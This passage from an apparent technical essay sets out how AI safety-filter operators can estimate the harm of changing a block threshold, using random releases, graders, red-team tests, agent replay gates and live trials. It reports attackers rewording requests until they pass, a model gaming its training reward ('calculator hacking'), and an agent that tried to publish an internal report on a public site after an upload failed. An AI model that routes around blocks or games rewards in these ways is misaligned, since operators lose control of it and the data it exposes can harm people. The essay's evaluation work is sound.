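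Minimizing variance under such a cap can make matters worse. If a harmful exchange does damage $d$, its contribution to the variance of the estimated damage grows with $d^2$, but the expected damage from releasing it grows only with $d$. The best release probability is then proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, so requests on a topic where harm would be 100 times as severe would get through ten times as often. This result is mathematically correct because the total damage depends mostly on the worst cases, but no operator should follow it.

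Setting the release probability to zero is safer for topics where one mistake could be catastrophic. If 500 of the 10,000 exchanges in the band concern such topics, random releases can measure only the other 9,500. The log can't show how many of the 500 withheld exchanges are harmful, so the operator has to narrow the range of 0 to 500 in another way.

### Generating the withheld responses

When harm can be judged from the text alone, the operator can generate the response to a blocked request without releasing it. The model answers under its production instructions and settings, the response goes into a restricted store, and a grader judges it. If the filter cut a response off partway, the model can finish it. The operator can do this for all 10,000 exchanges in the band, so the estimate needs no importance weights and has no sampling error from random release. This takes computing time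 and grading, and the operator must guard a collection of potentially dangerous text.

Generating and grading the model's responses also shows how often the model would have refused by itself. A request for malware may score 0.85 and still get a harmless answer, but a grader who sees only the request can't know that. Since the model may answer the same request differently each time, the operator can generate several responses and average the grades.

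OpenAI uses a similar technique, called deployment simulation, to predict how a new model will behave. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the technique on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Across three of the releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of those in production.

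The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was much further off. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, but the true rate was 35.2. Overall, the simulation did no better for that model than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it usually did better for rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools that depend on outside information. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

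A filter's operator has an easier task in one respect, because it already has the real model and requests and doesn't need to predict future traffic. Tools are still difficult to handle, and an agent's blocked action has to be rerun from a saved state. The simulation also covers only one response. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but someone who gets the first step of a dangerous procedure may well ask for the second.

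Generated text also can't settle harm that appears only after release, for which the operator still depends on random releases or on assumptions.

### Correcting the grader

Ten thousand responses are a lot for people to read, so the operator will probably use a language model as the grader. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. It then flags 90 of the band's 100 harmful responses and 99 of its 9,900 harmless ones. The raw count of 189 is almost twice the true number of harmful responses, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

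The same problem arises at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform that measures daily what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the result far more than missed violations do. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the measured share. They therefore tune the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms.

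If the operator knows the grader's error rates, a simple correction is available. Let $g$ be the share of responses that the grader flags, $\mathrm{TPR}$ the share of harmful responses that it flags, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share of harmless ones. The true share of harmful responses, $\theta$, satisfies

$$g=\mathrm{TPR}\,\theta+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\theta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta=\frac{g-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

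Here that gives $(0.0189-0.01)/(0.90-0.01)=0.01$, or 100 harmful exchanges. Dobi and colleagues call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after two epidemiologists who used it for medical screening.

The corrected count is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1.5% and the operator assumed 1%, the corrected count would be about 156 instead of 100. If the operator assumed 2% when the true rate was 1%, the count would be negative. If people check the grader on 1,000 harmless responses and find 10 false alarms, the uncertainty in that rate alone gives the corrected count a standard error of about 35. Reducing the standard error to 10 would require checking over 12,000 harmless responses, more than the band contains.

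*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore combines the correction with a confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to report the grader's measured error rates with confidence intervals, and not to assume that error rates measured on one model apply to another.

Using a grader's error rates measured on other data is especially risky with a filter, because the responses in the band come from requests that a classifier had already scored as dangerous. A grader may rarely mislabel cooking recipes as harmful but often mislabel legitimate toxicology. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the grader on a random subsample of the same items they use to measure prevalence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the error rates in the estimate and offers a version in which they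 vary by type of output.

### Choosing cases for human labels

People can correct the grader more efficiently if they don't read cases uniformly at random. In the example, they could read all 189 flagged responses, which removes the 99 false alarms without any estimate of the false-alarm rate. Ten harmful responses remain among the 9,811 that the grader passed. If people read a random 5% of those, about 491, each harmful one they find counts 20 times. The standard error of the total is then

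$$\sqrt{10\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}}\approx 14$$

That takes about 680 labels. A uniform random sample of 680 responses would have a standard error of about 37. Random release at 1% has a standard error of 99.5 and lets through one harmful exchange on average. There is therefore no good reason to release anything when people can judge the harm from the text. The calculation assumes that the human labels are correct.

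Pinterest's system uses a gradual version of this idea. It draws content for labelling with a probability proportional to

$$v_i\,(s_i^{\gamma}+\varepsilon)$$

where $v_i$ is the number of views of item $i$, $s_i$ is its risk score from existing safety models, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the score matters. The small number $\varepsilon$ ensures that even items with very low scores can be drawn. Inverse weights keep the estimate unbiased. At the same labelling budget, this sampling found between 6.0 and 11.4 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. This is evidence from content moderation, where the items have already reached users.

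Dobi and colleagues also tested different values of $\gamma$ in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and 10,000 labels. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because such a steep rule gives low-scoring violations very large weights.

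If the score were a calibrated probability of violation, the square-root rule would set $\gamma$ to 0.5. Real scores aren't calibrated, so an operator has to try several values of $\gamma$ on a pilot sample. A poor score makes the result less precise but not invalid. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score progressively worse at identifying violations, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%.

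### Red-team attacks have no propensity

Red-team and synthetic prompts can show whether a filter catches a particular attack. Suppose testers write 200 successful jailbreaks, of which 20 score below 0.80, 60 fall in the band between 0.80 and 0.90, and 120 score 0.90 or above. The current threshold of 0.80 catches 90% of them. The looser threshold of 0.90 would catch 60%, letting through 60 more of these attacks.

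How much more harm it would let through in production depends on how often users attempt such attacks. If real attacks had the same mix of scores as the testers' prompts, about 100 would fall in the band if users made 333 attacks during the log, and about 10 if they made 33. The testers' results would be the same either way. Testers wrote or selected the prompts without any known probability of drawing them from production traffic, so there are no probabilities to weight the results by. Repeating the test with 20,000 attacks would measure the catch rate more precisely but wouldn't give the rate of harm in production.

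Williams and colleagues show that this is a problem even when the prompts come from real users. They compared deployment simulation with an existing OpenAI test made up of production prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. For the kinds of disallowed content whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the test did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) add in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that models may recognize artificial prompts as tests, which could distort the responses an operator collects even if the filter scores the prompts normally.

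Researchers without access to production logs can start from public conversations instead of invented attacks. Williams and colleagues found that simulations based on WildChat predicted production rates less well but were still informative. But a harm that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges will rarely appear in a sample of public chats.

Red-teaming is most valuable for topics where the operator has ruled out random release. If a single attack scores 0.85 and gets the model to produce working instructions for a weapon, it shows that the looser threshold would make catastrophic harm possible. The operator may then reasonably keep the current threshold for that topic without knowing how often anyone would try the attack.

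## When a new threshold changes what users and agents do next

When a filter blocks requests, users rephrase them, attackers look for wording that passes, and agents try something else. A new threshold can therefore change which requests arrive. Every estimate so far has assumed that it changes only the filter's decisions, and that the same requests would arrive in the same words under either threshold. Bottou and colleagues built this assumption into their question at Bing by asking what would have happened if users hadn't reacted to the change.

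To see what the assumption leaves out, let $g_t(s)$ be the density of harmful cases at score $s$ while the filter runs at threshold $t$. The earlier formulas used $r(s)f(s)$, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The additional harm from moving the threshold from $t_0$ to $t_1$ is now

$$H(t_1)-H(t_0)=\int_{t_0}^{t_1} g_{t_0}(s)\,ds+\int_0^{t_1}\big[g_{t_1}(s)-g_{t_0}(s)\big]\,ds$$

Random releases estimate the integral over the band. The integral from 0 to $t_1$ is the reaction. It covers every score below the new threshold, including cases that both thresholds release, so those cases no longer cancel out.

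Users' and agents' reactions can make a looser threshold more or less harmful than replay suggests. Suppose the 100 harmful exchanges in the band between 0.80 and 0.90 come from 100 different people, and 40 of them currently rephrase the request until it scores below 0.80 and gets through. At a threshold of 0.90 they would succeed the first time, so loosening adds 60 harms instead of 100. But suppose also that 2,000 harmful exchanges already score below 0.80. If news of a looser filter attracted 5% more of them, that would add another 100 harms. Replay also leaves out reactions to a tighter threshold. If it shows 80 harms prevented, but 30 of the senders would rephrase and get through, the true figure is 50.

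### Users who rephrase, leave or hold back

Users react to refusals in different ways. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes one student who rewrote a request after ChatGPT declined it and another who replied with an insult and ended the chat. In both cases ChatGPT had said it was unable to do the task, so neither refusal was a safety block. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users either escalate or stop interacting when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. The wording of a block can therefore affect what users do next, and an operator who changes the message and the threshold together will have trouble separating the two effects.

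A block can also deter people. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studies 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook uses a classifier to score each comment for violence and incitement, then hides comments above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. The study uses regression discontinuity, comparing people whose comments scored just below a threshold with people whose comments scored just above it. These comments are closely alike, so a difference in what the commenters do next is probably an effect of the hiding or deletion.

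After Facebook deleted a comment, its author broke the rules less often. The author also posted less at first, but only the drop in rule-breaking lasted. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants broke the rules less too. Hiding a comment had small effects that weren't statistically significant, perhaps because Facebook warns the author only when it deletes the comment.

The study measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. A user who learned to word threats so they scored below the threshold would therefore look the same as one who stopped making threats. This difference matters for a safety filter because rephrased requests are the ones that get through.

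An operator can estimate how blocking affects senders' later behavior from an ordinary log, without random releases, by comparing senders just above and below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, requests scored 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but the filter blocks only the latter. The log records what both groups of senders do over the following week, though not what a blocked request would have led to. If graders read the later requests, the operator can also distinguish people who gave up from people who found better wording. The result applies only to users near the current threshold, so it is more useful for predicting the effect of a move to 0.78 or 0.82 than of a move to 0.90.

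### Agents that try again after a refusal

Agents react within seconds, and many react the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the programming agent usually looks for a safer route after a block. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial. In those sessions, a different threshold could have changed everything after the first action it affected.

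When an agent can't complete a step, the alternative it tries may be riskier. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which the filter blocked. The upload failed for technical reasons, but a filter block could have led the agent to try the same thing.

A limit on denials can also change how long an agent keeps working. Suppose the third denial brings in a human, and an agent attempts three actions in a row, scored 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88. At a threshold of 0.80, all three are denied and a human steps in. At 0.90, all three run and the agent continues, possibly for hours. A log collected at 0.80 has no record of that later work, which may include actions that score far below both thresholds.

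Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much we can learn from a log in such cases. In their terms, an episode is one recorded run of an agent, and a gate is the rule that acts on the scores. A stopping gate ends the episode at the first action that scores too high. A retry gate blocks such an action and lets the agent try something else.

Their method replays each logged episode under the new gate until the first point where the two gates would make different decisions. There are three possible results:

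- The episode agrees if the gates never differ, and its logged outcome stands.
- The episode stops if the new gate would end it. Harm done before that point still counts, and the operator declares in advance that no harm follows.
- The episode continues differently if the agent would carry on after a decision that the log doesn't contain.

The probability of harm under the new gate is the sum of the three parts:

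$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{harm})=P_{\text{log}}(\text{harm, agrees})+P_{\text{log}}(\text{harm before the stop})+P_{\text{new}}(\text{harm, continues})$$

The log contains every term except the last. For example, suppose an agent takes four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate blocks scores above 0.94. A stopping gate would still allow any harm from the first two actions but would prevent any from the last two. With a retry gate, the agent would respond to a refusal it never received in the log, so the log doesn't show what it would do next.

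Replay works well for stopping gates. In one test, it predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live runs. The difference was within the margin of three percentage points that Zhao and colleagues had set in advance. Replay assumes that the model, its tools and its users stay the same, and that the agent doesn't change its behaviour because it expects the gate.

When a looser gate would allow an action that the stricter gate blocked in the log, the episode would always continue differently, because the agent would carry out that action. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the log can't show how often this would cause damage. Suppose a gate has blocked every action, and an action does damage only under some condition that the log doesn't record. Removing the gate would cause damage whenever that condition holds, but the log looks the same whether it holds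 10% or 90% of the time.

One recommendation is for operators to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe and then replay stricter ones. This is good advice for a new system in a sandbox, but it doesn't help an operator who needs to know whether a more permissive gate is safe.

### Reruns from saved states

The operator can sometimes fill in the missing term by experiment. They save a copy of the agent's working environment just before each high-scoring action, restore it later, apply the new gate's decision and let the agent continue. They need to rerun only the episodes whose outcome under the new gate can't be determined from the log.

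Zhao and colleagues tested this on 7,200 episodes in which an agent worked on command-line tasks in a sandbox. Harm meant breaking a written policy, for example by accessing the network or changing files outside permitted folders. The original gate let every action run. They then evaluated two retry gates. Gate 1 blocked at least one action in 14% of episodes, and the stricter gate 2 did so in 41%. They fixed their predictions before looking at the live results. The table gives the share of episodes with harm.

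| Method | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Each refusal counted as a stop | 0.244 | 0.100 |
| Blocked actions deleted from the log | 0.311 | 0.190 |
| Log plus reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |

Gate 2's decisions matched the log in 4,271 episodes, 387 of which were harmful. The gate blocked an action in the other 2,929. In 92 of those, the block came at the last step, when the agent had no moves left, and 23 had already done harm. Rerunning the rest produced 730 more harmful episodes, bringing the total to 1,140 out of 7,200, or 0.158.

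The log-only ranges are wide because the log contains no refusals. An agent that gave up after every refusal would produce the lower figure, and one that broke the policy whenever it had another step would produce the upper one. Gate 2's range extends above 0.345, the share of episodes that are harmful with no gate, so we can't rule out from the log that the stricter gate increases harm.

Counting refusals as stops is the same calculation as replaying a tighter threshold, and in the experiment it overstated the benefit. The predicted reduction in harm for gate 1 was 10 percentage points, from 34.5% to 24.4%. The live reduction was 5.7 points, so over two fifths of the predicted benefit was lost when the agent tried again. For gate 2, about a quarter was lost.

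Zhao and colleagues had decided to approve a gate only if they could show with 95% confidence that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. Using the reruns, they approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, and the live runs led to the same decisions. They could not have decided on either gate from the log alone. An analyst who treated the stop-based estimates as accurate would have approved gate 1 and rejected gate 2, because that method also underestimates how often the agent finishes its task.

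The reruns needed 15% as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live on all 7,200 tasks. A smaller live test, just large enough to reach both decisions reliably, would have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns. These comparisons exclude the calls that produced the log, which is reasonable for an agent already in use. If the operator had to create the log specially, the smaller live test would need less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. The operator also has to save the environments during logging, and in this experiment they took up 441 GB.

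The accuracy of a rerun depends on how closely the restored environment matches the live one. If the chance of harm in a restored run differs from the live one by at most $\gamma$, the estimate is off by at most $\gamma$ times the share of episodes that continue differently. For gate 2, a difference of five percentage points could move the estimate by about two points, more than the experiment's margin of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues checked only that the files had been restored correctly. In all four of their rerun experiments, the estimate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points lower than live harm, which made the gate look slightly safer than it was.

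An operator considering a looser threshold could restore the environment to its state before each blocked action in the band and run the action in isolation. Rerunning all 10,000 cases would remove the need for importance weights and put no real system at risk. But harm is far rarer in the running example than in this experiment. If 1% of the harmless actions looked harmful in the restored environment, they would add 99 false harms to the 100 real ones.

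The evidence comes from a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline booking service. The agents were two open-weight Qwen models, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, and neither was trying to evade oversight. A stronger or less cooperative agent might react to refusals quite differently.

Human users can't be restored from a saved state, but a language model can simulate them. In the benchmark *Useless but Safe?* (2026), simulated users ask again after a refusal and make their harmless purpose clearer. Such a simulation can show how a filter handles a given reaction, but estimating how often real users react that way requires the log or a trial.

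### When the harm happened and whether the agent knew

A stopping gate prevents only the harm that would have come after the stop, so measuring how much it prevents also requires a log field for when harm occurred. If the log records only that harm occurred at some point in an episode, the analyst has to assume the worst and treat all harm in stopped episodes as if it came before the stop.

Using a log of 300 episodes that recorded harm at each step, Zhao and colleagues could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would allow harm in at most 6.4% of episodes. Without the step-level record, the limit rose to 15.9%, because they had to count 37 episodes as harmful instead of 12. A gap remained with a log of 1,000 episodes, where the limits were 5.1% and 11.1%, because more episodes reduce sampling error but don't show which harms came before the stop.

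For agents, then, the operator should record the time of each harm as well as the time of each decision. In some settings, the operator can recover the timing afterwards. In the airline simulation, Zhao and colleagues did this for all 1,200 episodes by rerunning the logged actions through a fixed checker.

They also tested what happens when the agent knows about the gate. They ran 400 tasks with no gate, with an unannounced stopping gate, and with the same gate described in the agent's instructions. The unannounced gate stopped 153 episodes, close to what replay had predicted, and the announced gate stopped 181. Harm occurred in ten episodes under each condition.

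The announcement therefore led to more interrupted work without visibly reducing harm, though ten harmful episodes are too few to detect a modest change. The extra text may also have affected the agent in ways unrelated to expecting a gate. Either way, the log from the unannounced gate gave the wrong stopping rate for the announced one. A company that publishes its new threshold, or mentions it in an agent's instructions, makes a second change that the old log doesn't cover.

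### Many requests from few accounts

Repeated attempts also distort estimates from random releases. Suppose someone sends the same blocked request until it gets through, giving up after 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of release, the chance that one gets through is 63%, as before. The inverse-propensity estimator gives that release a weight of 100, so its estimate for this person averages 63 harmful exchanges. At a threshold of 0.90, the first attempt would have passed, and the person would have had only one harmful exchange.

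The estimator is still unbiased for the requests that arrived, but most of those requests were sent only because the filter had blocked earlier ones. Counting each retry separately also inflates the number of wrongful blocks, since a harmless user who asks five times before giving up adds five to the count.

Making one random draw per account, instead of one per request, solves this. The filter then releases every request in the band for 1% of accounts and blocks them all for the other 99%. The persistent user has a 1% chance of getting through, needs only one attempt in that case, and adds one harmful exchange to the estimate on average. The released accounts are in effect using a threshold of 0.90 throughout, so their logs record how people behave under it.

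The price is a higher variance. If account $k$ would send $n_k$ harmful requests in the band, and $e$ is the release probability, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat N)=\frac{1-e}{e}\sum_k n_k^2$$

This gives the earlier standard errors of 99.5 for 100 separate accounts and 315 for ten accounts with ten requests each. If one account sends 90 requests and ten others send one each, the standard error is about 896, and nearly 90% of logs contain no harmful release.

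The exact upper bound also now applies to harmful accounts rather than harmful exchanges. If the log contains no harmful release, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the band holds at most 298 harmful accounts. If each could send ten harmful requests, they could produce up to 2,980 harmful exchanges. An operator can limit the damage by returning an account to normal blocking after, for example, three releases, but the log then has no data on what the account would have done next.

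Fixed draws don't stop an attacker who opens new accounts, since 100 accounts give the same 63% chance as 100 fresh draws. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention possible exploitation by malicious users as one reason to avoid randomized experiments in content moderation. An operator should keep the release rule secret and, where possible, link accounts that share a payment method or device.

When harms cluster by account, intervals that treat rows as independent are too narrow, even without random releases. In the replay where 80 harms fell between 0.70 and 0.80, the number in a similar month would vary by about 9 if the harms came from 80 unrelated users, but by about 28 if they came from eight accounts with ten each, because each additional or missing account changes the total by ten. Analysts should therefore bootstrap whole accounts instead of rows, although the resulting interval is unreliable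 when only a handful of accounts did harm.

An operator may also have to group requests by their text, not only by account. *WildChat* (2024) identifies the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in its public collection of chats and counts how many users sent each one. People who copy the same prompt will tend to get similar scores and similar answers. A single script can also look like many independent users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds huge spikes in conversations and apparent users in a later version of the collection, coinciding with a rise in templated conversations that look automated. Removing those conversations cut the spikes by more than half.

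### Retraining on traffic the filter has shaped

Attackers' reactions add up when the operator keeps updating the filter. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold by 0.04, and attackers reword their requests to score 0.02 lower. The operator then cuts the threshold by another 0.02, and attackers lower their scores by another 0.01. If this pattern continues, with each response half the size of the cut before it, the threshold settles 0.08 below where it started, twice the original cut. If attackers always matched the full cut, the threshold would never settle.

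Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. Its central idea is a stable model, one that best fits the population it has produced. Retraining leads to such a model if each change in the model causes a small enough change in the population. That result assumes that every outcome becomes known, which isn't true for a lender or a safety filter.

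*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* removes this assumption. In each round, the lender publishes a model, applicants respond to it, and the lender accepts those who score above a fixed threshold. The lender then retrains the model only on the accepted applicants' outcomes. This can push the model to the wrong end of its range even if no applicants react to it, as the earlier example with two types of applicant showed.

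The paper's solution is to give each rejected applicant a range for the probability of repayment and to train against an upper limit on the loss within that range. Let $\theta_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds and $\theta^*$ the stable model that the lender would reach with complete information. Then

$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|\le \eta^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+\frac{1-\eta^t}{1-\eta}\,\kappa$$

Here $\eta$, which must be below 1, limits how much of a change in one model carries over into the next. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest error that missing outcomes can cause in a single update, and it shrinks when the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the ranges. After many rounds, the distance is at most $\kappa/(1-\eta)$, which is $2\kappa$ when $\eta$ is 0.5 and $10\kappa$ when $\eta$ is 0.9. Small errors in each update can therefore add up to a large one if people react strongly. The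 theorem guarantees this bound, but not that the model converges.

In a lending simulation with 400 rounds and 100,000 applicants per round, this method came closer to the stable model than any other method that lacked complete information. A doubly robust method diverged, possibly because a fixed threshold violates its assumptions. The new method used the true limit on how fast the repayment probability changes between similar applicants. Setting this limit 50% too high or too low hardly changed the final loss, but a limit that is too low can invalidate the method's guarantee.

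Since accepted cases alone can't establish that limit, the paper suggests estimating it from a small number of randomly accepted applicants. The version it tests most fully also assumes that applicants with the same features always have the same chance of repaying, whatever the model. For a safety filter, this assumption would fail if attackers learned to phrase harmful requests as homework questions, because the same text would then be more dangerous. The theorem also requires the population to change gradually with the model, but crossing a decision threshold can change someone's behaviour abruptly.

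A stable filter needn't be a good one. If a filter blocks so many legitimate biology questions that researchers switch to another provider, the remaining biology traffic will be mostly suspicious. The filter will fit that traffic well, so retraining on it will give the operator no reason to loosen the filter.

### When a small live trial is needed

An operator can first calculate how large a reaction would reverse the decision. Suppose again that one harmful release is as bad as 50 wrongful blocks. Loosening the threshold in the running example avoids 9,900 wrongful blocks, which would justify up to 198 additional harms. The band accounts for 100 of those harms, so the change stops being worthwhile if reactions add another 98. Since 2,000 harmful exchanges already score below 0.80, a 5% increase in their number would be enough. A reaction of that size is plausible, and neither random releases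 of single requests nor reruns of an agent would detect it.

The direct way to measure the reaction is to give a random group of accounts the new threshold and compare all the harm they cause, at any score, with the harm from everyone else. The 2,000 existing harms add noise to this comparison. If each comes from a different account, a trial with 1% of accounts has a standard error of about 460 harmful exchanges. With half of all accounts, the standard error falls to about 90, which is still almost as large as the reaction that matters. That larger trial would also release about 50 harmful exchanges from the band.

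The comparison is more precise if the analyst counts only what accounts do from their first request that scores in the band, because both thresholds treat an account identically until then. If the accounts that send such a request go on to cause 50 harms below 0.80, the standard error of the 1% trial is about 122. This comparison leaves out people who are attracted by rumours of a looser filter but never send a request in the band.

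Small trials are much better at measuring common reactions, such as how often harmless users retry or how often an agent finds another way to finish its task. They also carry little risk when the operator wants to tighten the filter. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 for 1% of accounts would block about 400 extra exchanges and show how many of the senders rephrase and get through. The only new risk is that some of those senders will turn to something worse, as agents sometimes do. If an agent runs in a sandbox that the operator can restore faithfully, the operator can rerun it under the new threshold to see how it reacts before involving any users.

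Before loosening the filter, an operator needs a live trial if users or agents could plausibly react in a way that would reverse the decision, and neither the existing log nor reruns can rule out that reaction. The trial is acceptable only if the operator could tolerate the worst harm that might result from a case the looser filter lets through. This excludes trials that let through requests for help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

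A well-run trial can still miss reactions that depend on its size. When only one account in 100 has the looser filter, attackers have little reason to search for it, and what they learn is useless to most other people. The operator can check for such reactions by expanding the trial in stages, say to 1%, 10% and then 50% of accounts, and waiting a few weeks at each stage. If the harm per account in the trial group rises as the group grows, attackers are probably adapting, and the first stage's results were too optimistic.
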